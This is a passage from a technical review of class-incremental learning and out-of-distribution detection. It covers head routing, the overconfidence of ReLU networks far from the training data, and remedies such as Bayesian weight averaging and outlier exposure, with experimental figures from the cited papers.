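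Even then, the system would still choose the right head, because the true task scores 51% and every other task only about 5%. The true task ranks first whenever every detector assigns more than 50% probability to the correct answer on an input, however many tasks there are. The bound limits the loss but does not predict accuracy. More tasks threaten accuracy because they raise the chance that at least one wrong head will outscore the right one. If each wrong head independently did so on 1% of inputs, 9 wrong heads would cause errors on about 9% of inputs, and 99 wrong heads on about 63%.

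Kim and colleagues also prove that good detection is necessary for a low total loss. Any classifier with a total loss of at most η contains a within-task predictor, a task predictor and a detector for each task, all with losses no greater than η. Adding up the probabilities of each task's classes gives the task predictor, and its outputs can serve as the detectors. The result therefore applies even to classifiers that weren't designed for detection.

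The proofs assume that no input belongs to two classes, which a photo of a cat sitting on a car would violate. They also assume that every test input belongs to one of the tasks already learned. The proofs describe what a finished system must achieve, but Kim and colleagues write that the theory "gives no guidance" on how to build a good detector.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* that a system can learn every task as well as possible and still fail to learn them all together. With the two heads above, adding 10 to both of head B's logits leaves its probabilities for car and truck unchanged, so its accuracy on its own task stays the same. But the combined system would now call every cat in the example a car or a truck.

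The same paper also proves that class-incremental learning is possible if detection is learnable for each task and the system forgets nothing. When tasks are equally common, the proof multiplies the error bound by the number of tasks. Detection is learnable under certain restrictions on the data, but Franc and colleagues' proof, described earlier, shows that it is not learnable when the known and unseen distributions are unrestricted.

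### What better detectors did for accuracy

In experiments with the small image networks of the time, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured detection by giving each head test images from its own task and from the other tasks, then averaging the AUROC over the heads. The systems with separate heads chose the class with the highest score across all heads, which is a special case of the product rule.

ODIN, one of the two detection methods tested, needs no retraining. It divides a head's logits by a temperature and changes each pixel very slightly to raise the confidence. It relies on this change raising confidence more for pictures of known classes than for other pictures. The test applied ODIN to nine existing systems on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. ODIN raised or lowered their AUROC by little more than two points at most, and accuracy moved in the same direction as AUROC for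 eight of the nine.

CSI changes the training by rotating each picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treating each rotation of a class as a separate class, so ten classes become forty. The network first learns features by contrastive learning, which brings pictures of the same class closer together in its internal representation and pushes the rest apart. An output layer then learns to distinguish all forty classes, with the rotated pictures serving as negative examples. At test time, the system scores the input in all four rotations and averages the results for each original class.

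Kim and colleagues combined CSI with HAT, which prevents almost all forgetting by protecting the units that matter for earlier tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, replacing ODIN with CSI raised HAT's AUROC from 77.8% to 84.5% and its accuracy over all classes from 41.2% to 63.3%. The same change raised the accuracy of SupSup, which selects a separate sub-network for each task, from 46.7% to 65.1%.

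These gains can't all be due to detection, because CSI also improved the features, raising HAT's within-task accuracy from 84.0% to 92.0%. Dividing merged accuracy by within-task accuracy gives the share of the right heads' correct answers that remain correct after merging. The table compares HAT with and without CSI. It omits ODIN, which made almost no difference to HAT. Tiny-ImageNet contains small pictures in 200 classes.

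| | Within-task accuracy | Merged accuracy | Correct answers that survive merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 tasks | 99.9% → 99.9% | 81.9% → 94.4% | 82% → 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 96.7% → 98.7% | 62.7% → 87.8% | 65% → 89% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 84.0% → 92.0% | 41.1% → 63.3% | 49% → 69% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 85.0% → 94.3% | 25.6% → 54.6% | 30% → 58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5 tasks | 61.2% → 68.4% | 38.5% → 45.7% | 63% → 67% |
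| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | 63.8% → 72.4% | 29.8% → 47.1% | 47% → 65% |

The evidence is clearest on the digits, where within-task accuracy was 99.9% both times, so the whole gain of 12.5 points came from choosing the right head more often. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, better within-task accuracy explains only about four to six points of the 22-point gain. On Tiny-ImageNet split into five tasks, it explains most of the gain, and the choice of head hardly improved.

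The table also shows that having more heads lowers merged accuracy. Without CSI, splitting CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks instead of ten reduced it from 41.1% to 25.6%, though within-task accuracy was almost unchanged.

Later systems started from stronger features. In 2023, Kim and colleagues introduced ROW, which gives each task a separate detection head and trains it with stored pictures from other tasks. Starting from a network pre-trained on other ImageNet classes, ROW reached 74.7% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. HAT reached 69.0% with the same pre-trained network but no stored pictures.

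### When AUROC and accuracy disagree

The exception among the nine systems was LwF (learning without forgetting), which discourages a network from changing its answers on old tasks while it learns a new one. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, ODIN lowered LwF's AUROC from 88.3% to 87.1%, but LwF's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. AUROC fell and accuracy rose on all six benchmarks.

Before ODIN, LwF had the highest AUROC of the nine systems but only the third-highest accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards classes from later tasks. AUROC doesn't measure this bias because it compares scores only within one head's classes. ODIN probably reduced the bias because it applies softmax to each task separately, which removes any constant offset between the tasks' logits. With ODIN, LwF's accuracy came close to the 52.9% of BiC, which has a built-in correction for this bias.

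Separate softmaxes can also cause errors. In a system called PASS, they led the model to assign test pictures to the first task's classes, because the gaps between logits were larger there than in later tasks. Kim and colleagues had to compensate by choosing different temperatures for different tasks.

Both cases are like the two-head example, in which each head was a perfect detector but the system still classified the cat as a car. Better detection within each head usually helps, but accuracy over all classes also depends on how scores compare between heads.

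Choosing the head with the most concentrated probabilities does not solve the problem, because an overconfident wrong head can give probabilities as concentrated as the right one's. HyperNet, another of the nine, was designed to choose the task this way, measuring concentration by entropy. On CIFAR-10 in five tasks, its accuracy was 49.3% with this rule and 53.4% when it took the highest logit instead.

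Researchers are still working on how to compare scores between heads. *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) adjusts the scores of heads that share one network, using compact feature statistics instead of stored examples.

### How this differs from forgetting

The routing problem can be large even when a model forgets hardly anything. HAT's digit classifier had 99.9% accuracy when it was told which task each input belonged to but only 81.9% without that information, so reducing forgetting further could have helped very little.

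Detection of unseen classes can also get worse while accuracy on old classes stays high. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, tracked iCaRL, which stores some examples of old classes and keeps training on them, as it learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks. Its accuracy on the first task stayed high, but its ability to distinguish first-task pictures from pictures outside all five tasks, measured with the energy score, fell by 35 AUROC points. The average energy score of first-task pictures had dropped from about 18 to 6, while the outside pictures scored between 6 and 8. Training on the stored examples keeps the old classes' scores in the right order relative to each other but doesn't keep them high.

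ElAraby and colleagues also compared several learning methods by how much their internal features had changed. Methods whose features changed more also forgot more, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation between feature change and lost detection was only 0.37 (p = 0.27), which could easily be chance. Those two figures together imply a small sample, so the comparison doesn't rule out a moderate link. The iCaRL result is stronger evidence that forgetting and lost detection can occur separately.

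Detectors that measure the distance to known examples also got worse, for a different reason. Over the five tasks, the median distance from a picture outside the known classes to the nearest known example shrank by about 28%. This happened because the new classes filled the space between the old ones, whose features had hardly moved.

Recency bias, the tendency to favour the most recently learned classes, is typical of systems with a single head that gains new outputs at each stage. Most or all of the training pictures at each stage show the newest classes, so training raises their logits relative to those of the older classes. Unlike recency bias, the two-head problem need not depend on the order of learning. If heads A and B learned separately and neither changed afterwards, the system would call the cat a car whichever head came first. Both problems occurred in LwF.

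Keeping the main network fixed does not remove recency bias. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a pre-trained network and trained only small additions and the classifier on top. They divided ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and other renderings of objects, into five tasks and treated the next task's classes as unseen until the system learned them. Their classifier was meant to limit forgetting by having each training example change only a small region of its function. Yet after four tasks it was much worse at separating unseen classes from old classes than from recent ones. Since the main network had not changed, the bias must have come from the parts they trained.

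### Classes that no head has learned

In the cases with two heads, one head had always been trained on the right class. In *Open-World Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) use the term "closed-world detection" for recognising inputs from the other learned tasks. Open-world detection also covers inputs from classes that no head has learned yet. They extend their theorems to the open-world setting, where a good system needs good open-world detectors.

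A system can choose perfectly between its heads and still fail on these classes. Suppose it receives a photo of a bird, and the detectors output 2% for cats and dogs (head A) and 1% for cars and trucks (head B). Both outputs are correctly low. But the earlier formula divides each output by their sum, which gives 67% to head A and 33% to head B. This removes the evidence that neither head fits, just as softmax does with low logits, so an open-world system has to examine the detector outputs before dividing them.

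In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers that learn in stages detect classes unseen in training. They combined four such classifiers with 15 detection methods and trained them on CIFAR-100, ten classes at a time, and on ImageNet, a hundred at a time. After each stage, they tested the systems on pictures from six outside collections.

With plain confidence as the score, the average AUROC was between 67% and 72% on CIFAR-100 and between 64% and 68% on ImageNet. A threshold that kept 95% of known-class pictures also let through 85% to 92% of the outside pictures. None of the 60 combinations had an average AUROC above 77% on CIFAR-100 or 72% on ImageNet. A new method by Miao and colleagues, which adds blended training pictures, raised the best average on CIFAR-100 by less than one percentage point.

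The learners often assigned higher confidence to outside pictures than to pictures of old classes, and their confidence was particularly high when they labelled outside pictures as one of the newest classes. Raising the confidence threshold to reject outside pictures would therefore reject many pictures of old classes first. In a detailed test with iCaRL, detection of outside pictures got worse quickly over the early stages and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling.

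Miao and colleagues attribute the low confidence on old classes to forgetting. Later results from ElAraby and colleagues suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since iCaRL's scores on its first task fell sharply while its accuracy there held up. OpenCIL's own ImageNet results also hint that detection doesn't simply follow accuracy. BiC had the best average AUROC, 69.4%, with an accuracy of 49.6%, while two other learners had accuracies above 52% but detected outside pictures less well. On CIFAR-100, however, the two more accurate learners were also the two better detectors.

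### When wrong labels enter later training

In these benchmarks, people supply correct labels for every new task. A system meant to find new classes by itself has to detect them first. Kim and colleagues point out that most work combining detection with staged learning still assumes the new labels are provided, because any detection error would carry over into the next round of learning.

*Incremental Deep Neural Network Learning using Classification Confidence Thresholding* (Leo and Kalita, 2021) describes a system that doesn't need such labels. The system adds an output to a trained classifier to catch pictures or texts from unknown classes. It sorts the caught examples into clusters, adds an output for each cluster and trains on the clustered examples. It then repeats this for the next unknown classes.

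A confident wrong label does harm here because it keeps the example from reaching the extra output. If this happens to most examples of a new class, the system may not discover the class. Missing some of them may not matter, because Leo and Kalita found that a few well-chosen examples are enough to learn a class. They worry more about the opposite error, where examples of known classes are grouped with the unknown ones. If this happens early, the system may build a new class around those examples and carry the mistake into every later round.

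Khare, Cao and Rehg (2021), in *Unsupervised Class-Incremental Learning through Confusion*, studied a similar problem in which unlabelled pictures arrive in batches, each containing a single class. The system must decide whether that class is new. If it mistakes a batch of ships for cars, it will train on ships labelled "car", which makes it more likely to accept the next batch of ships as cars.

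The method tests the decision by training a copy of the classifier with the batch as a new class. If the batch shows a class the system has already learned, the copy has two labels for the same kind of picture, and its accuracy on the old label falls sharply. The method treats a drop of more than 60% as a sign that the class is familiar.

On photographed house numbers, this method found all ten digits and reached 88.1% accuracy, close to the 89.2% of BiC, which was given the true labels. An earlier method, which used distances between features to detect novelty, found 8.8 of the ten digits on average and reached 46.8%. The missing digits can explain at most about 12 points of its shortfall, so the rest must come from other causes, such as wrong labels in training or single digits being split into several classes, which lowers measured accuracy. The learners also differed in other respects,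 so the comparison doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Finding every class doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. On CIFAR-10, the new method found all ten classes but reached 67.4%, compared with 74.9% for BiC.

More recently, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) found in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* that a classifier became more overconfident as it trained on its own answers. Its classes formed a tree, such as species within larger groups. It had a few labelled pictures of each known species and many unlabelled pictures, some of which showed unseen species. The right answer for an unseen species was the smallest group in the tree that contained it. When the classifier was at least 95% confident about an unlabelled picture, it gave the picture a provisional label, known as a pseudo-label, and then learned from it.

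The classifier assigned most of the correct labels early in training. Later, it gave pictures of unseen species more and more specific labels, until many were in too narrow a group. Wallin and colleagues measured the error as the number of steps in the tree between the classifier's answer and the correct one, averaged over classes. On iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, with ten labelled pictures per species, a classifier that ignored the unlabelled pictures was 0.84 steps off on unseen species. One that learned from its own labels separately at each level of the tree was 1.11 steps off. This form of self-training was worse on unseen classes than no self-training in all nine comparisons, which covered three image collections and three amounts of labelled data.

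Wallin and colleagues let the classifier label a picture as belonging somewhere within a group, without choosing between the group itself and one of its species. They also stopped accepting new labels for a group after the early wave of assignments, a step they call age-gating. Together, these changes reduced the error on unseen species to 0.73 steps. Correct labels for all the unlabelled pictures would have reduced it to 0.37 steps, so wrong or missing labels still caused much of the error. In a similar test with twenty labelled pictures per species, the version without age-gating improved quickly at first and then got worse as training continued.

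These classifiers were trained on one fixed collection, and the unseen species in the test also appeared among the unlabelled training pictures. In staged learning, each new class may be absent from all earlier training data, labelled or not, and the classifier that has to detect it may already have been trained on earlier wrong labels.

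## The view that the shape of the network's function is to blame

One explanation for high confidence on unseen classes is the kind of function a network computes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier built from ReLU units becomes almost certain of some class far from its training data, in nearly every direction. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. The proof assumes nothing about the training data or the loss, so better data would not remove the effect as long as the theorem's conditions hold.

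### Why confidence approaches 100% along a ray

For a given input, units with positive sums are on and pass those sums along unchanged, while the rest are off and contribute nothing. Across inputs that share the same pattern of on and off units, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. A chain of such steps is equivalent to a single one, so within that pattern every logit is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant).

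A network with N units has at most 2^N such patterns, so they divide the input space into a finite number of regions. The regions have flat sides and are convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. Convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling don't change this.

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outward along the ray from the origin through x. If x is a photograph, this multiplies every pixel value by α. The ray can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex and the whole stretch in between would have to belong to that region too. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

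In this last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The gap between classes j and k is

α(v_j − v_k) · x + (a_j − a_k),

which grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the class with the largest v_k · x takes a share of the probability that approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5α)). That is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

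The theorem has two conditions. The first is that no region may give two classes identical weights, since the gap between their outputs would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, unless its output is constant. The second is that the result holds only for "almost any" x, which excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest v_k · x.

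With temperature scaling, the network still becomes overconfident, but at a larger α. Dividing the logits by T reduces the gap from 0.5α to 0.5α/T, so with T = 10 the network reaches 99.3% confidence at α = 100 instead of α = 10. The same temperature lowers the confidence at α = 1 from 62% to 51%, so the user also loses information about ordinary inputs.

To test how much magnification the effect needs in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers.

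### A classifier that becomes unsure far away

Hein and colleagues also proved a contrasting theorem for radial basis function networks, an older design that measures how close an input lies to stored examples. The logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ a_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the sum runs over the training examples x_l. Each example contributes a bump centred on itself, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

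The theorem states how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of Σ|a_jl − a_kl|. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of about 2.5 is enough to keep both probabilities between 49% and 51%.

Classifiers therefore need not be nearly certain far from the data, though some are. The theorem does not show that a radial basis function network can classify photographs as accurately as a ReLU network. Hein and colleagues described the search for a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

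A test point's distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to whether a model can infer its value. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example in which a model learns a repeating function. The test points whose values followed from the training data and the repeating pattern were, on average, farther from the data than those whose values did not. A model that abstained on distant points would tend to abstain on the ones it could predict correctly.

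### An extra class that wins far away

One repair is to add a class for "none of these". If its logit has the same form as the others, the theorem applies to it as to any other class, and a known class can still have the highest logit in many directions. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, gave the extra class a logit that grows faster. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last hidden layer, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares, with only positive weights. If all the features double, the ordinary logits roughly double and the extra one roughly quadruples.

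Rashid and colleagues proved that, for any network with this extra class, no known class's probability can approach 100% as α grows. They also proved that for ReLU networks, under conditions like those of the original theorem, the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction.

Neither result establishes how large α must be before this happens. Suppose the two known classes have logits of 0.5α and 0, and the extra class has a logit of 0.02α² − 6. At α = 10, the leading known class still has 99.3% of the probability, and at α = 20 it has more than 99.9%. The extra class overtakes it only at about α = 34. Training determines where this crossover occurs, and Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 outlier pictures.

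The method was tested on two kinds of unfamiliar input. The far-away inputs were noise multiplied by 10,000. The others were images from four other collections and two kinds of noise at normal brightness. The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Noise × 10,000 | Average of the six other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 77.2% |
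| Gaussian mixture fitted to the network's features | 0% | 66.0% |
| Plain extra class, trained on outliers | 20% | 27.5% |
| Extra class with squared features, trained on outliers | 0% | 25.9% |

The plain extra class had an error bar of 20 points on the magnified noise, which is consistent with one complete failure in five runs. Squaring the features removed that risk. On the six other sets, the two extra-class methods differed by less than their error bars, so squaring can't explain the large improvement over the ordinary network, which more likely came from the outlier pictures. The Gaussian mixture, which scores an input by how common its features are in training, was perfect on the magnified noise but failed to reject two thirds of the more realistic images.

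### Averaging over uncertain weights

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to keep a two-class ReLU network from approaching certainty. Their experiments mainly used a Laplace approximation, which can be applied to a network that is already trained. It centres a Gaussian distribution on the trained weights, narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly raise the training loss and wide where it would make little difference.

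If the weights are uncertain, so is the gap between the two logits. Let the gap have mean m and variance v. The averaged probability is then approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

Far along a ray, m and the standard deviation of the gap both grow in proportion to α, so v grows as α². The top and bottom of the fraction therefore grow at the same rate, and z approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, under this approximation, the limit of z is no larger than ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the average weight vector and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. Averaging also doesn't move the boundary between the two classes, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

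A limit below 100% can still be too high. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) made the variance grow faster by adding infinitely many ReLU features, spread across the input space, in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. The weights of these features average zero, so the features don't change the mean logits, but the variance they add grows as α³. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, with m = 0.5α.

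| α | Single weights | Variance α² | Variance α³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 69% | 56% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% | 52% |

With the added features, confidence provably approaches 1/C for any number of classes C, if similar approximations hold. The earlier theorem covers only two classes, and in experiments with ten, the last-layer method did not always lower confidence much. On noise multiplied by 2,000, it lowered the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, but that of a network trained on handwritten digits only from 100% to 99.9%. Treating the weights of all layers as uncertain, which takes more computation, lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%.

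The gains were smaller on unmagnified pictures. The last-layer method reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. Confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The method changed the level of the scores much more than their order. It also needed some information about outliers, since Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to set the width of the weight distribution.

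The infinite-feature method has almost no effect near the training data in its basic form, because the added variance is close to zero there. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore applied it to the network's internal layers too, where an input may be far from the training examples even if its pixels are not. They measured false positive rates at 95% true positives, averaged over five outside test sets:

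| Trained on | Ordinary network | Last-layer method | With infinite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 63.0% |

These are the best results, from a version tuned with synthetic noise. The guarantee far from the training data is the same for all three networks, yet the CIFAR-100 network still accepted almost two thirds of the outside pictures.

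Averaging several separately trained networks offers less protection. Once each ReLU network is almost certain of some class, their averaged prediction hardly changes as α grows, and its confidence is close to 100% if they all chose the same class. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that the uncertainty of such ensembles, and of networks with Monte Carlo dropout, settles at a fixed level as a single feature grows, whether or not the networks agree. The proof requires that every logit keeps responding to that feature.

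### Networks with normalisation layers

The ReLU theorem doesn't directly apply to transformers, the design behind most language models and many image models. Many transformers replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that behaves like ReLU for large inputs. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change the output.

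Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits computed after such a layer are bounded, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalisation, a related technique common in image networks, keeps the logits bounded for the training data but not for inputs arbitrarily far from it.

Bounded logits can still allow extreme confidence. With 100 units, the normalised values form a vector of length 10. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by as much as 10, ignoring any constant. A difference of 10 gives 99.995% confidence. Learned scaling factors after the normalisation can make the difference larger.

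*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a more general result for infinitely wide networks, a standard idealisation, trained to convergence on squared error. A single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps its expected output within a finite bound for every input. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The paper extends the bound to many other designs, including some with the attention layers that transformers use, provided the network starts with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation.

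Their experiments used small networks that predict numbers. One set of networks was trained to predict a structural measure of proteins, then tested on proteins larger than any in training. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in the answers, and those without it explained 31%, although the two kinds performed nearly equally on proteins of familiar size. The experiments did not measure a classifier's confidence. Ziomek and colleagues also note that a stable prediction far from the data may not be correct.

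### How far away unseen classes are

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object that the theorem concerns inputs that image classifiers hardly ever receive. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so nobody can magnify a photograph without limit, and a digit with brighter pixels is still the same digit. Magnification looks important in two-dimensional illustrations because it is the most obvious way to create an outlier. In the paper's tests of deep networks, by contrast, unfamiliar pictures usually produced weaker features than the training pictures did, which shrinks the logits and lowers confidence.

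In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern in convolutional networks and transformers across eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy on equally common classes, that guess is 1/K for each class. Some of the datasets contained corrupted photographs or drawings of known classes, so the finding is not only about unseen classes. But it shows that real inputs can become less like the training data without following the path that the theorem describes.

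Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much this cause matters. They trained a small image network on each of five collections and used the other four as outliers. An uncertainty score based on the softmax probabilities gave an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on how common the input's features were in training gave 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar inputs landing in regions of high confidence, together with overlap between the known classes. They attribute the 7.4 points still missing from a perfect score to known and unfamiliar pictures that produce the same features.

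The split depends on the data. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, they attributed 9.7 points to the first cause and 1.5 to the second. For one trained on CIFAR-100, the figures were 2.0 and 17.5. The split also depends on how well they estimated which features are common, since a better estimate would move points from the second cause to the first.

Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, but they found a related effect within the permitted range of pixel values. They took the magnified noise from their earlier test and reduced every pixel value above the maximum to the maximum. Ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images on all four datasets tested. Limiting pixel values therefore doesn't prevent high confidence on meaningless images, although a camera would seldom produce such images.

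The theorem also matters more where inputs have no fixed maximum. Ulmer and Cinà, who had medical records in mind, proved that increasing a single feature is enough to push a ReLU network towards certainty, if no two class scores change at the same rate with that feature. In such records, a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit could be a thousand times too large.

A photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed, however, has ordinary brightness and may lie close to photographs of known breeds. The theorem describes what happens as α grows and sets no minimum for confidence at α = 1, so it is consistent with either 62% or 99% confidence in such a photograph. The same is true of foreign inputs in class-incremental learning, such as pictures of cats given to a head trained on cars and trucks, because they also have normal brightness.

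Remedies that lower confidence on inputs far from the training data can fail to lower it on nearer ones. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise, its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Its average confidence on pictures from CIFAR-100 stayed at 76.4%.

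## The view that missing negative examples are to blame

The noise experiment by Hein and colleagues also tests a second explanation, based on the training data rather than the network's form. If a head's training pictures show only cats and dogs, cross-entropy never penalises it for high confidence on a ship. On this view, the head has to learn low confidence on other inputs from negative examples, which are inputs that belong to none of its classes.

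Real examples of unseen classes are unavailable in advance, so the methods train on stand-ins. Nearly all of them minimise a sum of two terms:

average cross-entropy on labelled examples + λ × average penalty for confidence on stand-ins.

The number λ sets how much the second term counts. A common penalty is −(1/K) Σ log p_k, summed over the K classes, which is lowest when every class gets probability 1/K. For the cat-and-dog head, the penalty is 0.69 at 50/50, 1.52 at 95/5 and 3.45 at 99.9/0.1.

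The effect of this objective depends on where the stand-ins lie. Let P_in(x) and P_out(x) be how often an input x occurs among the labelled examples and the stand-ins. The probability of class k that minimises the sum is then

(P_in(x) · P(k|x) + λ · P_out(x) / K) / (P_in(x) + λ · P_out(x)).

Where only stand-ins occur, this fraction equals 1/K. Where stand-ins overlap with a known class, the network becomes less confident in right answers. With ten classes and λ = 1, a picture that is certainly of a cat but equally common in both sets should get only 55% for cat. Where neither set has any examples, the fraction is 0/0 and the objective does not constrain the network's output. The network's confidence there depends on how it generalises from the stand-ins.

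### Noise and worst-case noise

Noise images are the easiest substitute for missing negative examples to produce. In CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), Hein and colleagues make half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and the other half by choosing every pixel at random. They then blur the noise images, stretch their contrast, and fill half of each training batch with them. On these images, they penalize the classifier by the logarithm of its highest class probability.

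A CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA still had an average confidence of 98.5% on images found by searching around the noise images. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) therefore runs such a search during training. It changes each noise image in 40 small steps to raise the network's confidence, moving no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and applies the penalty to the result. With ACET, confidence after a stronger search at test time was 11.2%.

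The table shows what the CIFAR-10 networks did with pictures they had not trained on.

| Average confidence on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classroom photographs | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on noise greatly lowered confidence on house numbers but made no useful difference on photographs of classrooms or unfamiliar objects. For the objects, which came from CIFAR-100, the AUROC stayed at about 85%. In digit classifiers, ACET similarly reduced confidence on pictures of clothing from 65% to 24%, but on handwritten letters only from 82% to 75%. No test error rose by as much as one percentage point across the four training collections, and some fell slightly.

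ACET networks are still subject to the ReLU theorem. Scaling up random noise by a median factor of 45 brought the CIFAR-10 ACET network back to 99.9% confidence. For the ordinary network, the median factor was 8.

### Real pictures and text

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large collections of real data in place of the missing negative examples. For CIFAR classifiers they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. They first trained an ordinary classifier, then trained it for ten more passes with the even-split penalty and λ = 0.5.

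Across eight test collections, the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 networks and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 networks. Three of the eight were artificial noise or shapes, which made the averages higher than they would be on photographs alone. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate on known classes rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. A network trained with the stand-ins from the start had an error rate of 4.26%, so the penalty need not reduce accuracy.

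The method also worked on text. With Wikipedia sentences as stand-ins, a small network that sorted newsgroup posts by subject improved its average score from 82.7% to 97.7% across ten outside collections, such as film reviews and emails.

The choice of stand-ins mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training pictures with added noise, the network soon memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Artificial pictures from a generative network raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real pictures raised it to 97.2%. More varied stand-ins also helped. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve, another detection measure, rose from 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as stand-ins to 85.1% with 30, and further classes added little. About 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures were enough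 for nearly the full benefit. This helps because the original collection is no longer available, and later work such as *DOS* (2023), on choosing a diverse set of outliers, uses a subset of 300,000.

A model of the known data, trained without negatives, failed on unseen classes as the classifiers did, and adding negatives partly corrected this. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable a picture is, on CIFAR-10, with the aim of rejecting pictures it found improbable. It usually rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures, for an AUROC of 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Training it to rate the stand-in negatives as less probable raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

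### The classes of other specialists

When several classifiers work together, each can use the others' classes as negative examples. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) starts from an existing method that trains an ensemble of specialists by letting only the network with the lowest loss learn from each training picture. Five networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 each became good at one to three classes.

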